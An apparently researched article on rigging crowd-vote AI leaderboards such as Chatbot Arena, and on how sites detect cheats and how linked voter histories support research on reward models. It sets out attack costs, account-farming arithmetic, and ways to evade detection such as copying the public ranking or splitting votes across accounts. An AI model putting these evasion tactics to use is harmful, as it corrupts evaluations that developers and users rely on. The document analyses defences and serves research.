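An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes over 98% of the battles in the example. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can use those other battles too. All the scores in a Bradley–Terry model are connected, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for example by lowering a close rival's score. The paper's simulated attacker tried to identify both models in every battle and voted accordingly.

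Using about 1.7 million historical votes, Min and colleagues found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. They count every battle as a vote, so their figure is comparable to the other study's interactions, not its 696 votes. An attack that needed 500 interactions would require 10 accounts at 50 actions each, which would cost about $49 even at the Japanese price.

The number of votes needed depends on which model the attacker promotes and how close the next one is, so a few hundred may not be enough to put the second-ranked model first. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a small Microsoft model called Phi-3-small-8k-Instruct climbed 15 places after about 27,000 rigged votes in a simulation, compared with one place after the same number of ordinary votes. At 50 actions per account, 27,000 votes would take 540 accounts, or about $140 at the US price. The attacker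 might have to spend more than $440 on recognising models, because the method works best when the attacker can recognise every model, not just the target.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a similar approach on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Raising a model two or three places typically required manipulating fewer than about 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. One of their methods raised 23 models by more than ten places with up to 10,000 added votes. Models ranked second to fourth were harder to move, partly because they had taken part in more battles.

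An attacker would need more votes on a large site than results from a small dataset suggest, so the percentage is a better guide than the number. Two per cent of 1.7 million votes would be 34,000, which would take 680 accounts at 50 actions each. Those accounts would cost about $177 at $0.26 each, or $3,352 at the Japanese price. A large number of honest votes is therefore a defence, and a login that drove away many honest voters would weaken it.

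A login does less against two other methods that Fleisig and colleagues describe. People who favour a model can ask only questions it handles well, such as those in a language where it is strong, and then vote honestly for the better answer. A limit per account still restricts how often they can do this, but there are no false votes to detect. A developer can also benefit if the ranking gains extra models that usually lose to its own model but beat its rivals. In the researchers' tests, adding ten copies of the most helpful extra model raised the promoted model by as much as 15 places, though usually by between one and seven. This works without dishonest votes, so requiring voters to log in doesn't hinder it.

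### What happened on sites that required a login

All of these attacks took place in simulations. There is less evidence from real sites, and the clearest example comes from 3D Arena. In *Preventing cheating*, a post on the project's forum, Ebert (as dylanebert) wrote that the site had recently added a login requirement to stop cheating and bots. Ebert wrote that the site had since seen some users trying to skew votes against certain models, and that it now excluded some users from the count.

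The login didn't end the cheating. It may have reduced it, but the post doesn't give the number of false votes before or after the change. The login probably also helped the site find and remove a cheat's votes, though how reliably a voting history identifies a cheat is a separate question.

Hugging Face accounts are easy to create, according to *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), a paper about another way of abusing AI rankings. TTS Arena, which ranks models that read text aloud, therefore requires more than a login. According to its *Voting* page, a voter's account must be at least 30 days old. The site also makes the visitor's computer solve a puzzle once per session, and again if the activity looks risky. It discards votes that look automated or coordinated.

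The age rule prevents someone from creating hundreds of accounts in the morning and voting with them in the afternoon. It does little against an attacker who creates accounts now and uses them next month, and it excludes honest newcomers. The puzzle is the same kind of test that Douceur analysed, so it adds a little work to each session without limiting the number of identities.

Another TTS Arena rule may matter more than either. Votes affect the public ranking only if the text came unchanged from the site's random selection and nobody has used it before. Visitors can still compare two voices on their own text, but those votes don't count. The rule makes it much harder to choose text that reveals a model or suits its strengths. A chatbot arena would lose more by copying the rule, because the questions people bring are a large part of what makes its ranking useful.

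### Betting on the ranking

A few hundred or even a few thousand dollars is very little for an AI company, and gamblers also have a reason to cheat, because people can bet on Arena's rankings through prediction markets, websites where users trade on future events. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026) describes a market on Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The winner is the company with the highest-ranked model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Castle sells bot detection and so benefits if people worry about this, but the incentive is real. A gambler with no connection to any AI company could profit from moving a model by one place, and the change would only have to last until noon. If Arena found and removed the false votes a day later, the market might already have paid out.

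Someone has claimed online, without proof, to have used a script to vote on the arena and won thousands of dollars from bets on the ranking. Arena's team denied that such an attack would work, saying that a simple script would not get past its defences and that it may filter out votes without the voter noticing. Critics replied that this described the defences in general and did not settle whether Arena had caught these particular votes. The paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues contains a note from Chatbot Arena that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking, which would also be true if an attack had gone undetected.

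## Can a voting history separate cheats from people who disagree?

To remove a cheat's votes, a site must first identify them. A persistent identifier helps because it lets the site examine all of an account's votes together. A hundred odd votes may form a pattern, even though each means little alone. However, most accounts have short histories, and honest people with unusual tastes leave odd histories too.

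### How many votes does it take to flag someone?

Ebert uses a binomial test to compare each 3D Arena account with the community consensus. Such a test uses the rate at which an ordinary voter agrees with the majority to calculate the probability that this voter would disagree as often as the account did. The site flags an account if the probability is below 0.00001, and it flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts.

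The paper reports this result as "99.75% user authenticity", but 31 flagged accounts out of 8,096 leaves 99.62%. A figure of 99.75% would mean about 20 flagged accounts. More importantly, the test can miss inauthentic accounts.

Suppose an honest voter agrees with the majority 70% of the time, slightly below the 73% to 83% agreement between visitors and experts that Chiang and colleagues found. The probability that such a voter disagrees eight times in a row is 0.3^8, or about 0.00007, which is above the threshold. The median account cast eight votes, so the test could not flag it even if every vote went against the majority. An account would need ten straight disagreements (0.000006) to be flagged, because the probability of nine (0.00002) is still above the threshold.

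| Votes cast | Disagreements expected from an honest voter | Disagreements needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | Impossible |
| 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 16 |
| 50 | 15 | 31 |
| 100 | 30 | 51 |

The test has almost no statistical power for most of the site's users, because 61.6% of accounts cast ten votes or fewer. But those accounts cast at most about 40% of the votes, so the test does cover the people who vote most.

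A cheat can go undetected even with a long voting history. The ranking has 19 models, so each appears in about 10.5% of battles if the site picks them evenly. Someone who casts 100 votes, always supports one favourite and otherwise votes honestly would disagree with the majority about 37 times, even if the majority disliked the favourite in every battle. That is fewer than the 51 disagreements needed for a flag.

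The strict threshold protects ordinary voters. If all 8,096 accounts belonged to people who agreed with the majority 70% of the time, the test would flag fewer than 0.1 of them on average. The 31 flagged accounts therefore almost certainly voted unusually, but their owners weren't necessarily dishonest. An animator who judges objects by their mesh might sincerely disagree with the majority 60% of the time, and the test would probably flag that person by the sixtieth vote.

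Chatbot Arena's early test compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models and combines the results into a running score. It checks the score at five random points in the first hundred votes, so a cheat cannot plan around the checks. At its stricter setting, the test missed 12 of 25 known abusers. The ones it missed had behaved normally some of the time.

### How can a careful cheat pass?

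A vote against a model that 90% of people prefer is more surprising than a vote against one that 55% prefer, but a count of disagreements treats them the same. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a likelihood test that accounts for the difference. For every vote in a user's history, the site uses past data to estimate how likely an ordinary voter would be to make that choice. It then multiplies these probabilities, so three votes against 90% favourites come to 0.001 and three against 55% favourites to 0.09. Finally, it simulates many ordinary voters and flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated histories are as improbable as the real one.

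A 1% threshold catches more cheats than 3D Arena's threshold, but it can also flag up to 1% of honest voters. The paper's data cover 477,322 users, so almost 4,800 people could be wrongly flagged. The average user cast only 3.5 votes, so any test has little data on each person.

In the researchers' experiments, the test detected a cheat who always voted for the target model and picked at random in other battles. It failed when the cheat followed the public ranking in those other battles, because the target appears in so few battles that the history as a whole looks normal. The test flags only improbable histories, and someone who always picks the higher-ranked model looks even more typical than an honest voter, who sometimes prefers the weaker model's answer.

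Cheats can disguise themselves by voting as ordinary users do in battles without the target model, and they lose very little influence by doing so. In simulations by Min and colleagues, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model from 92nd place to 87th, whether the attacker skipped those battles or voted normally in them.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a way to catch cheats who copy the ranking. The site adds random noise to the scores before publishing them and keeps the true scores private, so a cheat who relies on the published scores will copy their errors. Suppose honest voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but the published scores reverse this. The cheat will choose B 60% of the time, and an honest voter only 40%. On average, it would take nearly 60 votes on pairs like this before the voting history was 100 times as probable for a copier as for an honest voter.

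More noise made cheats easier to detect in the experiments, but it also moved models further from their correct ranks. This is a serious drawback for a leaderboard, whose purpose is to publish the correct order. When the leading models are nearly tied, even a little noise can put the wrong one first. A cheat can also evade this method by reading the answers and voting honestly whenever the target model is absent, which takes longer but doesn't require the published ranking.

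### Repetitive voters, surprising votes and many accounts

Some cheats can be detected because they repeat the same choice. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that flags users who make the same choice many times in a row, including the choice not to vote, and discards their next 200 votes. The rule removed 80% of the gain in rank achieved by an attacker who skipped every battle without the target model, even when it took 100 repetitions to trigger.

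The attacker can escape this rule by voting at random in the other battles. The likelihood test detects that, and it also detects one of the researchers' more efficient attacks, which rigs battles between other models too. But when the attacker using this second method cast normal votes about 20% of the time, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its gain.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking how each person's votes affect the ranking. Honest votes on a variety of models should sometimes help a given model and sometimes hurt it, so a voter whose every vote improves one model's position is suspicious. They note that this check might require a login. They also recommend preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting, which would stop attackers from skipping the ones they can't use. This limit would also inconvenience visitors who only want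 the answers. The researchers add that cheating remains hard to detect if a group shares the work or a voter rigs only some votes.

Limits on votes per account make the first of these problems worse. In the earlier example, the attacker spreads 696 false votes across 900 accounts, which is less than one vote per account, so no test of a single account could find a pattern. The limit makes the attack more expensive but also hides it, unless the site can connect the accounts in some other way, such as by a shared device.

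Because attackers can use many accounts, Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes, which works without any login. Their filter discards a vote if the losing model had a high chance of winning, based on the existing scores. At the strictest setting, which discarded votes when that chance was above 70%, the two most efficient attacks still raised the target model by six and seven places, compared with ten places each without the filter.

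The filter also deletes honest votes for the model that is behind. Suppose model A has won 75 of 100 votes against model B, and another 100 honest voters then split the same way. The filter keeps their 75 votes for A and discards their 25 for B. A now has 150 wins out of 175, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale grows from 1.10 to 1.79, although voters' preferences have not changed.

### Do the tests remove honest dissent?

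The main objection to comparing voters with the majority is that it penalises people who sincerely disagree. If a site removes these voters, opinion looks more uniform than it is, and no one can detect the loss from the remaining data.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, people whose answers failed quality checks. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered 16 survey questions about their experience of crowd work, and 40 were spammers. The team scored everyone with three common measures of reliability, then removed more and more of the lowest scorers.

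On the survey, none of the measures beat the policy of treating everyone as genuine, which is right for 81% of the participants. On the harmful-language ratings, two of the three measures beat that policy, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they did best at 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average answers away from those of the genuine participants. The measures also tended to reduce the variety of answers.

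The measures failed because most spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out usually gave less varied answers than honest participants, not more random ones. Someone who answers "No" to everything will agree with the majority fairly often if "No" is the most common answer. In simulations, measures based on agreement caught random clickers well but missed people who always gave the most common answer. Filtering by agreement can therefore remove careful participants who disagree with the majority while keeping some who never read the questions.

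This evidence comes from two datasets of ratings and survey answers, and it may not apply to votes between models. If an arena randomizes which model appears on the left, for example, someone who always clicks on the left will match the majority only about half the time, and the repetition is easy to spot. But arenas also have questions on which careful people disagree, as Zhao and colleagues found with their four students. They point out that a cheat can exploit this by asking open questions, where either vote looks reasonable.

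### Can a site judge voters without relying on the majority?

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models, because people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This method is less likely to mistake dissenters for cheats, but it needs many votes per person and still judges each voter against the majority. They also suggest asking voters for reasons, which could discourage careless voting but takes everyone more time.

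Another approach is to compare people with others who share their background. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built NUTMEG, a statistical model that allows each group its own correct answer to a question. They tested it on simulated data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority. Its estimates of each person's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an established method that assumes one correct answer for everybody.

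The simulation favoured the new method because everyone in a simulated group had the same true opinion, as the method assumes. The method was also less accurate about the minority's opinions, partly because it had fewer answers to learn from. To use it, an arena would need to know each voter's group, which a Google login doesn't provide. The site could infer groups from voting behaviour, but then a hundred accounts run by one cheat might look like a minority with a shared taste.

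A site can compare voters' choices with their own earlier ones instead of with the majority's. It shows the same pair of outputs again, with the sides swapped, and checks whether the voter makes the same choice. SciArena's researchers made the same choice 94% of the time. At that rate, 98% of honest voters would repeat at least eight of ten choices, but only about 5% of people who click at random would. Repeats are easy to arrange on 3D Arena, which uses a fixed set of 100 images, and harder where visitors write their own prompts. However, the median 3D Arena user casts fewer than ten votes in total. The test also misses a cheat who always votes for the same model, because that voter will repeat every choice.

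People with unusual taste can pass attention checks, such as the off-topic answers on RSI Arena, but so can cheats who are paying attention. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues recommend considering how long people take as well as their answers to the checks. This should remove fewer dissenters, although honest people sometimes fail a check too.

A site that isn't sure whether a voter is cheating can also give that person's votes less weight instead of deleting them. MACE usually works this way when researchers use it to combine answers. If 20 of 100 voters sincerely prefer model B and the rest prefer A, removing the minority cuts B's share of the vote from 20% to zero. Halving their weight cuts it to 11%, which is less distorted but still wrong. Halving the weight of a cheat's votes means the cheat needs twice as many accounts for the same effect, which is a weak deterrent when an account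 costs 26 cents.

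## What can be learned when votes are linked to the same person?

Besides helping to catch cheats, a persistent identifier lets researchers see which votes came from the same person. They can then calculate more accurate error bars, test a reward model on people whose votes it wasn't trained on, and check whether differences in taste between people last. They can also fit a reward model to each individual, although most arena visitors cast too few votes for this to work well.

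### How many independent votes does an arena have?

Error bars on a ranking often treat every vote as a separate piece of evidence. But fifteen votes from one person tell us less than fifteen votes from strangers, because someone who likes glossy surfaces will probably favour them every time. Statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective votes = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

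Here n is the number of votes, k is the number of votes per person, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. If ρ is 0, one person's votes are no more alike than strangers' votes, and all n count as independent votes. If ρ is 1, each person's k votes count as one.

3D Arena has 123,243 votes, or 15.2 per account. If ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 14.2 × 0.05 = 1.71, and the votes are equivalent to about 72,000 independent ones. Error bars shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the correct ones are about 1.3 times as wide as those calculated without accounting for repeat voters. This value of ρ is an assumption. The effective sample would be about 108,000 if ρ were 0.01, and about 32,000 if it were 0.2. A site can estimate ρ from its own data, but only if it knows which votes came from the same account.

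The formula also assumes that everyone casts the same number of votes, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. Suppose nine people vote once and a tenth person votes 11 times. The average is two votes per person, but more than half of the votes come from someone who cast 11. A better value for k is the average over votes instead of over people, which is 6.5 here.

The difference is large on Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers 1.26 million of its votes, with about 398,000 different voter codes, or 3.2 votes per code. With k at 3.2 and ρ at 0.05, the effective sample is about 1.14 million. But the most active 1% of codes account for 22% of the votes, which raises the average over votes to at least 14 and lowers the effective sample to at most 760,000.

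The figure of 72,000 for 3D Arena applies to questions that every vote helps to answer, such as whether voters favour the object on the left. But a single generator's score depends mainly on the battles in which it appears. With 19 generators, each one appears in only 1.6 of the average account's 15.2 battles, so allowing for repeat voters would hardly widen the score's error bars unless ρ were much higher.

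Researchers can resample by person to avoid choosing a value for ρ. They draw people at random, take all of each person's votes, refit the ranking, and repeat this several hundred times. The spread of the results gives the error bars.

Votes can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to who cast them. For example, a change to the site can affect all voters in the same week, and correcting for such effects requires only the date of each vote. Chen and colleagues estimated a monthly trend in Arena's votes with a standard error of 0.07 points when they allowed only for correlation between votes on the same two models, and 0.18 when they also allowed for correlation between votes cast in the same week.

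### Does a reward model work for new people?

Developers normally test a reward model on votes that they kept out of its training. If they choose these votes at random, the same person's votes can end up in both the training set and the test set. The model may then score well because it has learned the habits of particular voters, and do worse for everybody else. To rule this out, researchers can keep all of each person's votes in the same set.

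Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared the two kinds of test on PRISM, the dataset of conversations between crowd workers and language models. They trained on a random half of the participants, repeating this for 20 different halves. A single reward model for everyone correctly predicted 64.3% of further choices by people in the training half and 64.2% of choices by the others.

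Results were similar on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a shared model that beat an off-the-shelf reward model by 3.0 percentage points for people in its training data and 2.9 for new people. So on both datasets, the shared models seem to have learned preferences that many people have in common. The researchers could compare people in the training data with new people only because the data include a code for each participant.

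Splitting by person does not prevent every kind of leak. PRISM participants often judged several answers to the same message, which produces pairs that share some text. Eldagla and colleagues therefore kept all pairs from one message on the same side of the split.

They also found an error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for fitting reward models to individuals. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected answer by its brackets, and this worked just as well for new people. Accuracy was about 98% with the error and 59% without it.

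### Which Arena releases identify voters?

Papers disagree about whether Arena's public data allow researchers to follow individual voters. The main reason is that they use different releases.

| Release | Contents | What links one voter's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 33,000 conversations with votes, April to June 2023 | An anonymised code for each user |
| Prediction contest, 2024 | Over 55,000 conversations with votes | Nothing |
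| Vote log, August 2024 | 1.8 million votes since April 2023, without the conversations | A scrambled code based on the network address |
| 100,000 conversations | Conversations with votes, June to August 2024 | Links between some votes, mostly within one sitting |
| 140,000 conversations | Conversations with votes, April to July 2025 | Links between some votes, mostly within one sitting |

The codes in the 2023 release cover more than 13,000 users, according to *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time. LMSYS (2024) removed personally identifiable information from the contest data. The contest's training file lists the models, prompt, answers and result of each battle, but has no column for the voter.

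Chen and colleagues used the August 2024 log, which has 491,867 voter codes. The description of the two newest sets of conversations comes from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), which combines them. Arena has since released the full history of its leaderboards, but this contains rankings, not individual votes.

No release combines long voting histories with the text of the conversations. The 2023 data include both voter codes and text but cover only a few months. The vote log covers almost 16 months but has no text, so a researcher can see whether a voter became harder to please over a year, but not what that voter disliked about the answers.

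### Did voters change, or did new voters arrive?

Chen and colleagues tested whether complaints that a chatbot has become worse could reflect a change in the people judging it. They used only votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, such as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and compared votes on the same pair over time. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. Among the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes both early and late in that period, the share rose for every pair and went from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

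Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. It was 1.63 points a month after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 points for easy questions in English.

A change in who was voting could still explain a rise in rejections. Suppose lenient voters reject both answers 10% of the time and strict voters 30%. If strict voters go from one third of the crowd to two thirds, overall rejections rise from 17% to 23%, although nobody has changed their mind. Without codes linking votes to the same person, researchers could not rule this out.

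Chen and colleagues used the codes in the vote log to compare each voter's earlier and later votes. Votes spanned at least a month for 24,508 codes, which made up 6% of all codes and accounted for 29% of the votes. Within the same code, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. For repeat votes on the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, but only 1,292 codes had such votes.

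Newer voters were also stricter. For each month later that people arrived, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote. So the rise in rejections doesn't come only from a change in who was voting.

These codes identify a network address, not a person, which weakens both comparisons. A code that lasts a year may belong to a university where many students vote, and the later students may be stricter than the earlier ones. A regular voter whose address changes gets a new code and looks like a newcomer, so if regular voters do become stricter, some of them will make newcomers look stricter too. An account code would avoid most of these problems if people kept using the same account.

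Even perfect codes would not explain why voters became harder to please. They may expect more from chatbots, or they may have learned to notice mistakes. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because the log does not record how closely people read or which other AI systems they used.

The change had little effect on which model won. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat, while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. Rankings from different months are therefore easier to compare than approval rates. A developer who trains a model on both 2023 and 2024 votes would mix two standards for an acceptable answer.

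### Do differences in taste last?

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much people's tastes differ, using votes from 128,317 English-language Arena battles between 105 models. They measured 13 features of each answer, including its length and whether it contained tables, emoji or links, and had a language model score its accuracy. For the average user, adding a table gives an answer a 54% chance of beating an otherwise identical one. But by their estimate, 42% of users would prefer the answer without the table, and 46% dislike emoji.

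Votes can show that tastes differ even when they aren't linked to the same person. Suppose web links in answers make no difference to the average voter. If nobody cares about web links, the more accurate answer should win equally often whether or not only one answer has them. If half of voters love them and half hate them, accuracy will decide fewer of the votes when only one answer has them. One analysis, which treated every battle as if it came from a different person, estimated that web links had an average effect close to zero but the widest spread of any feature.

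Unlinked votes cannot show whether these differences last. Perhaps 42% of people never want tables, or perhaps everyone dislikes them for 42% of questions, because a table is useful for comparing phones but not for a condolence letter. One vote each from many strangers would look the same in both cases, but two votes from each person, on different questions, would distinguish the cases. If the preference depended only on the person, both votes would always agree about tables. If it depended only on the question, they would agree about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²).

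Real votes also contain mistakes, so even people with fixed tastes would sometimes contradict their own earlier votes. SciArena's researchers did so in 6% of repeated comparisons.

Most of the potential benefit of personalisation depends on users having lasting tastes. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that gets answers from ten models and shows each user the one that best suits them. If each user's tastes were known, the chosen answer would beat the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the comparison, 65% of the time. An answer chosen from the question alone would win 54% of the time, and one chosen using tastes estimated from 40 votes would win 60% of the time.

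All these figures rest on the assumption that a user's tastes stay the same from one question to the next. The researchers adjusted for the prompt with three summary scores, which cannot capture everything that makes a table useful. If tastes depend more on the question than the researchers assumed, a history of 40 votes is less informative.

PRISM is better suited to this problem because it links each participant's conversations. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that tries to separate a person's lasting traits from what they want in a particular conversation. Its predictions were 4.3 points less accurate when a new conversation was unlike the person's previous ones, compared with drops of 17.8 and 14.4 points for two earlier methods. Much of what the earlier methods learned about a person may have been about a topic instead. But unusual conversations could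 also be harder to predict for any method, including one that ignores who is voting.

Few datasets follow the same people long enough to show how their tastes change, so *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated the change by altering the preferences of some PRISM participants. With a moderate amount of change, its software did 4.0 points better than a method that always picks the answer it currently rates highest. This is evidence that software can adapt to new tastes, but not that people's tastes change this much.

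### How many people cast enough votes?

Personal reward models need several votes from each person, and even large datasets contain few people who have cast enough. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) filtered the 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2023, which came from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 per user, and kept 131 users. It also filtered PRISM and kept 723 of the 1,500 participants.

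| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| People before filtering | 13,383 | 1,500 |
| People kept | 131 | 723 |
| Median pairs per person | 7 | 22 |
| Median different prompts per person | 6 | 14 |
| Total pairs | 1,338 | 16,705 |

More than 1% of Arena's users may have voted often enough to be included. Ryan and colleagues required at least five pairs per person, but they also removed votes for other reasons. They had a language model rate whether each prompt was the kind for which personal taste matters, then kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed, since these are more likely to involve taste than quality. Someone who voted on thirty arithmetic questions could therefore be excluded despite voting often.

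PRISM's 22 pairs per person also contain less information than 22 independent comparisons would. Participants could judge several answers to one message, and the researchers turned these judgements into pairs. Four answers make six pairs, but someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already settled the comparison between A and C. The pairs also come from a median of five conversations per person, which further reduces the effective sample size.

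Requiring a login does not ensure enough votes from each person. Eldagla and colleagues required at least 50 usable pairs per person in their study of Community Alignment, but only about 300 of 3D Arena's 8,096 accounts cast more than 50 votes.

### Do personal reward models predict better?

With so few votes per person, training a separate reward model for everyone would mostly capture noise. Many methods therefore build each person's reward from parts that everyone shares. Cai and colleagues use this formula:

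r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + w_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

Here r_i is the reward that person i gives to answer y for prompt x. Each of the K components φ scores answers the same way for everybody, and the weights w_i1 to w_iK determine how much each component counts for person i.

Suppose one component measures detail and the other warmth. Answer P scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and answer Q scores 1 and 2. For someone who gives detail a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2, P is worth 2.6 and Q is worth 1.2. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this gap of 1.4 into an 80% chance of choosing P. For someone with the weights reversed, P is worth 1.4 and Q is worth 1.8, so the chance of choosing P falls to 40%. The software works out real components from everyone's votes, so they don't come with labels like "detail" and "warmth".

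Cai and colleagues used two components, so the software has to learn only two weights for each new person. Everyone starts with the same weights, which the software adjusts once using that person's votes. Training finds starting weights from which a single adjustment works well for many people, and emphasizes those whose choices are hardest to predict.

The table below compares personal reward models with a single shared one. Scores are the percentage of choices predicted correctly, so guessing would give 50%. Llama is Meta's family of language models, and its sizes are in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The differences come from unrounded scores where available.

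| Study and data | Shared model | Personal model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | 64.4 | 64.9 | +0.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 67.8 | 68.8 | +1.0 |
| Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, PRISM, Llama 3B | 56.6 | 60.2 | +3.7 |
| Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, PRISM, Llama 8B | 57.1 | 58.5 | +1.4 |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM, Llama 3B | 61.7 | 61.5 | −0.1 |
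| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM, Llama 8B | 64.3 | 63.1 | −1.2 |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM, Llama 70B | 63.5 | 64.0 | +0.5 |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | About 67 | About 67 | Less than 0.1 either way |

The largest gain, 3.7 points, is over a weak shared model. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues seem to have used the same test data as Ryan and colleagues, since both papers list identical scores for two earlier methods. Yet the shared models of Ryan and colleagues were right 61.7% and 64.3% of the time, more often than the personal models of the same sizes from *EpiPersona*. One likely reason is that Ryan and colleagues trained their shared models on the unfiltered data, which contain many more votes. At least on PRISM, adding votes from other people has improved accuracy more than making better use of a person's own history.

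Cai and colleagues' gain of 0.5 points is a fairer comparison, because both models use the same underlying reward model. Their method reached 65.3% with a newer reward model, but some of that improvement may not come from personalisation. Most of the other personal methods they tested on PRISM did no better than the shared model, and LoRe did worse, at 63.0%.

Gains were larger on the Reddit data, in which 40 people had each judged thousands of pairs of summaries. The researchers used 100 pairs from each person in the training group and 50 from each new person. Using 150 pairs from each person in the training group raised the gain only from 1.0 to 1.2 points.

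Eldagla and colleagues tested personalisation more directly. They divided each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, then set the personal part to zero. Predictions for 200 Community Alignment participants hardly changed, although these people had a median of 225 pairs. The personal part did not help even for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. For new people with five pairs, adding it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because it fitted the noise in those few votes. The personal part did not help on PRISM either.

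Their method can detect strong personal tastes. When the researchers altered the PRISM data so that two groups of people had opposite preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that their model represents badly.

This seems to conflict with Fradkin and colleagues' estimate that tastes vary widely. Both could be right if people's preferences depend mostly on what they are asking. Votes would then vary a great deal, but a person's past choices would be little help in predicting the next one. The studies also used different people and different ways of describing answers, which could also explain the conflict. To settle the question, researchers would need Arena conversations linked to the same voters over several months.

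Voting histories are more useful when there is no shared model trained on similar votes. Ryan and colleagues asked Llama 70B to predict Chatbot Arena votes without any such training. Each extra vote from a person's history, up to 15, improved its accuracy by about 0.8 points. Descriptions and examples drawn from these histories raised its accuracy from 57% to 62%. But a shared model of the same size, trained on Arena votes, reached 71%.

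A reward model's average accuracy can also hide people whose choices it predicts badly. Cai and colleagues' method was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM participants whose choices it predicted worst. Each person made few choices, so the method would score below 50% for some people by chance. A developer would need linked votes to check whether it also predicts badly for the same people on a second set of votes.

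### Do researchers need to know voters' names?

None of these methods uses a person's name. PRISM's paid participants appear in the data only under codes, which were enough to split the data by person and fit personal reward models.

Ryan and colleagues checked the descriptions their software had written from people's votes against those people's answers to PRISM's questionnaire. A language model judged whether each description strongly matched what the participant had said they wanted. With Llama 70B, 56% of descriptions matched the right person, compared with about 46% when the researchers paired them at random. The votes therefore revealed a little about what people wanted.

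Knowing people's demographic details, such as age and country, did not consistently improve predictions of their choices. When Ryan and colleagues gave Llama 70B these details, it predicted 53.9% of choices correctly, slightly fewer than with no personal information (54.4%). With examples of the person's earlier choices, it reached 57.8%. Llama 8B also did better with earlier choices, but the smaller Llama 3B did better with demographic details.

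For these purposes, a collector needs a code for each person that stays the same throughout the study. A login can provide this code even if the person uses a false name, but a long record of their prompts and votes may still reveal who they are.

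## Does a verified account show that its owner made the judgement?

A persistent code helps researchers study a voter only if the same person made all the judgements under it. A login doesn't establish this, because an account holder can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer, let a program do the whole task, or lend, rent or sell the account. In each case the login is genuine and the judgements go under the same code.

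Most of the evidence comes from platforms that pay people for small tasks, and much of it concerns surveys rather than votes between models. Some of these platforms inspect identity documents, which arenas don't, so their evidence shows what remains uncertain even after a strict account check.

### One survey on two platforms

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Prolific caters to academic researchers, while MTurk is older and more general. On both, participants had to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98%, meaning clients had accepted almost all of their earlier work.

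The researchers recorded copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using AI.

| | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 49 |
| Flagged for AI use | 4 (8%) | 41 (83.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 3% to 19% | 71% to 91% |
| From closely related network addresses | 0 | 20 (40.8%) |

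Samples of about 50 are too small to give a precise rate for either platform, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. The intervals don't allow for mistakes in flagging, and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI. Their method would wrongly flag someone who writes answers in a word processor and pastes them in, and it would miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

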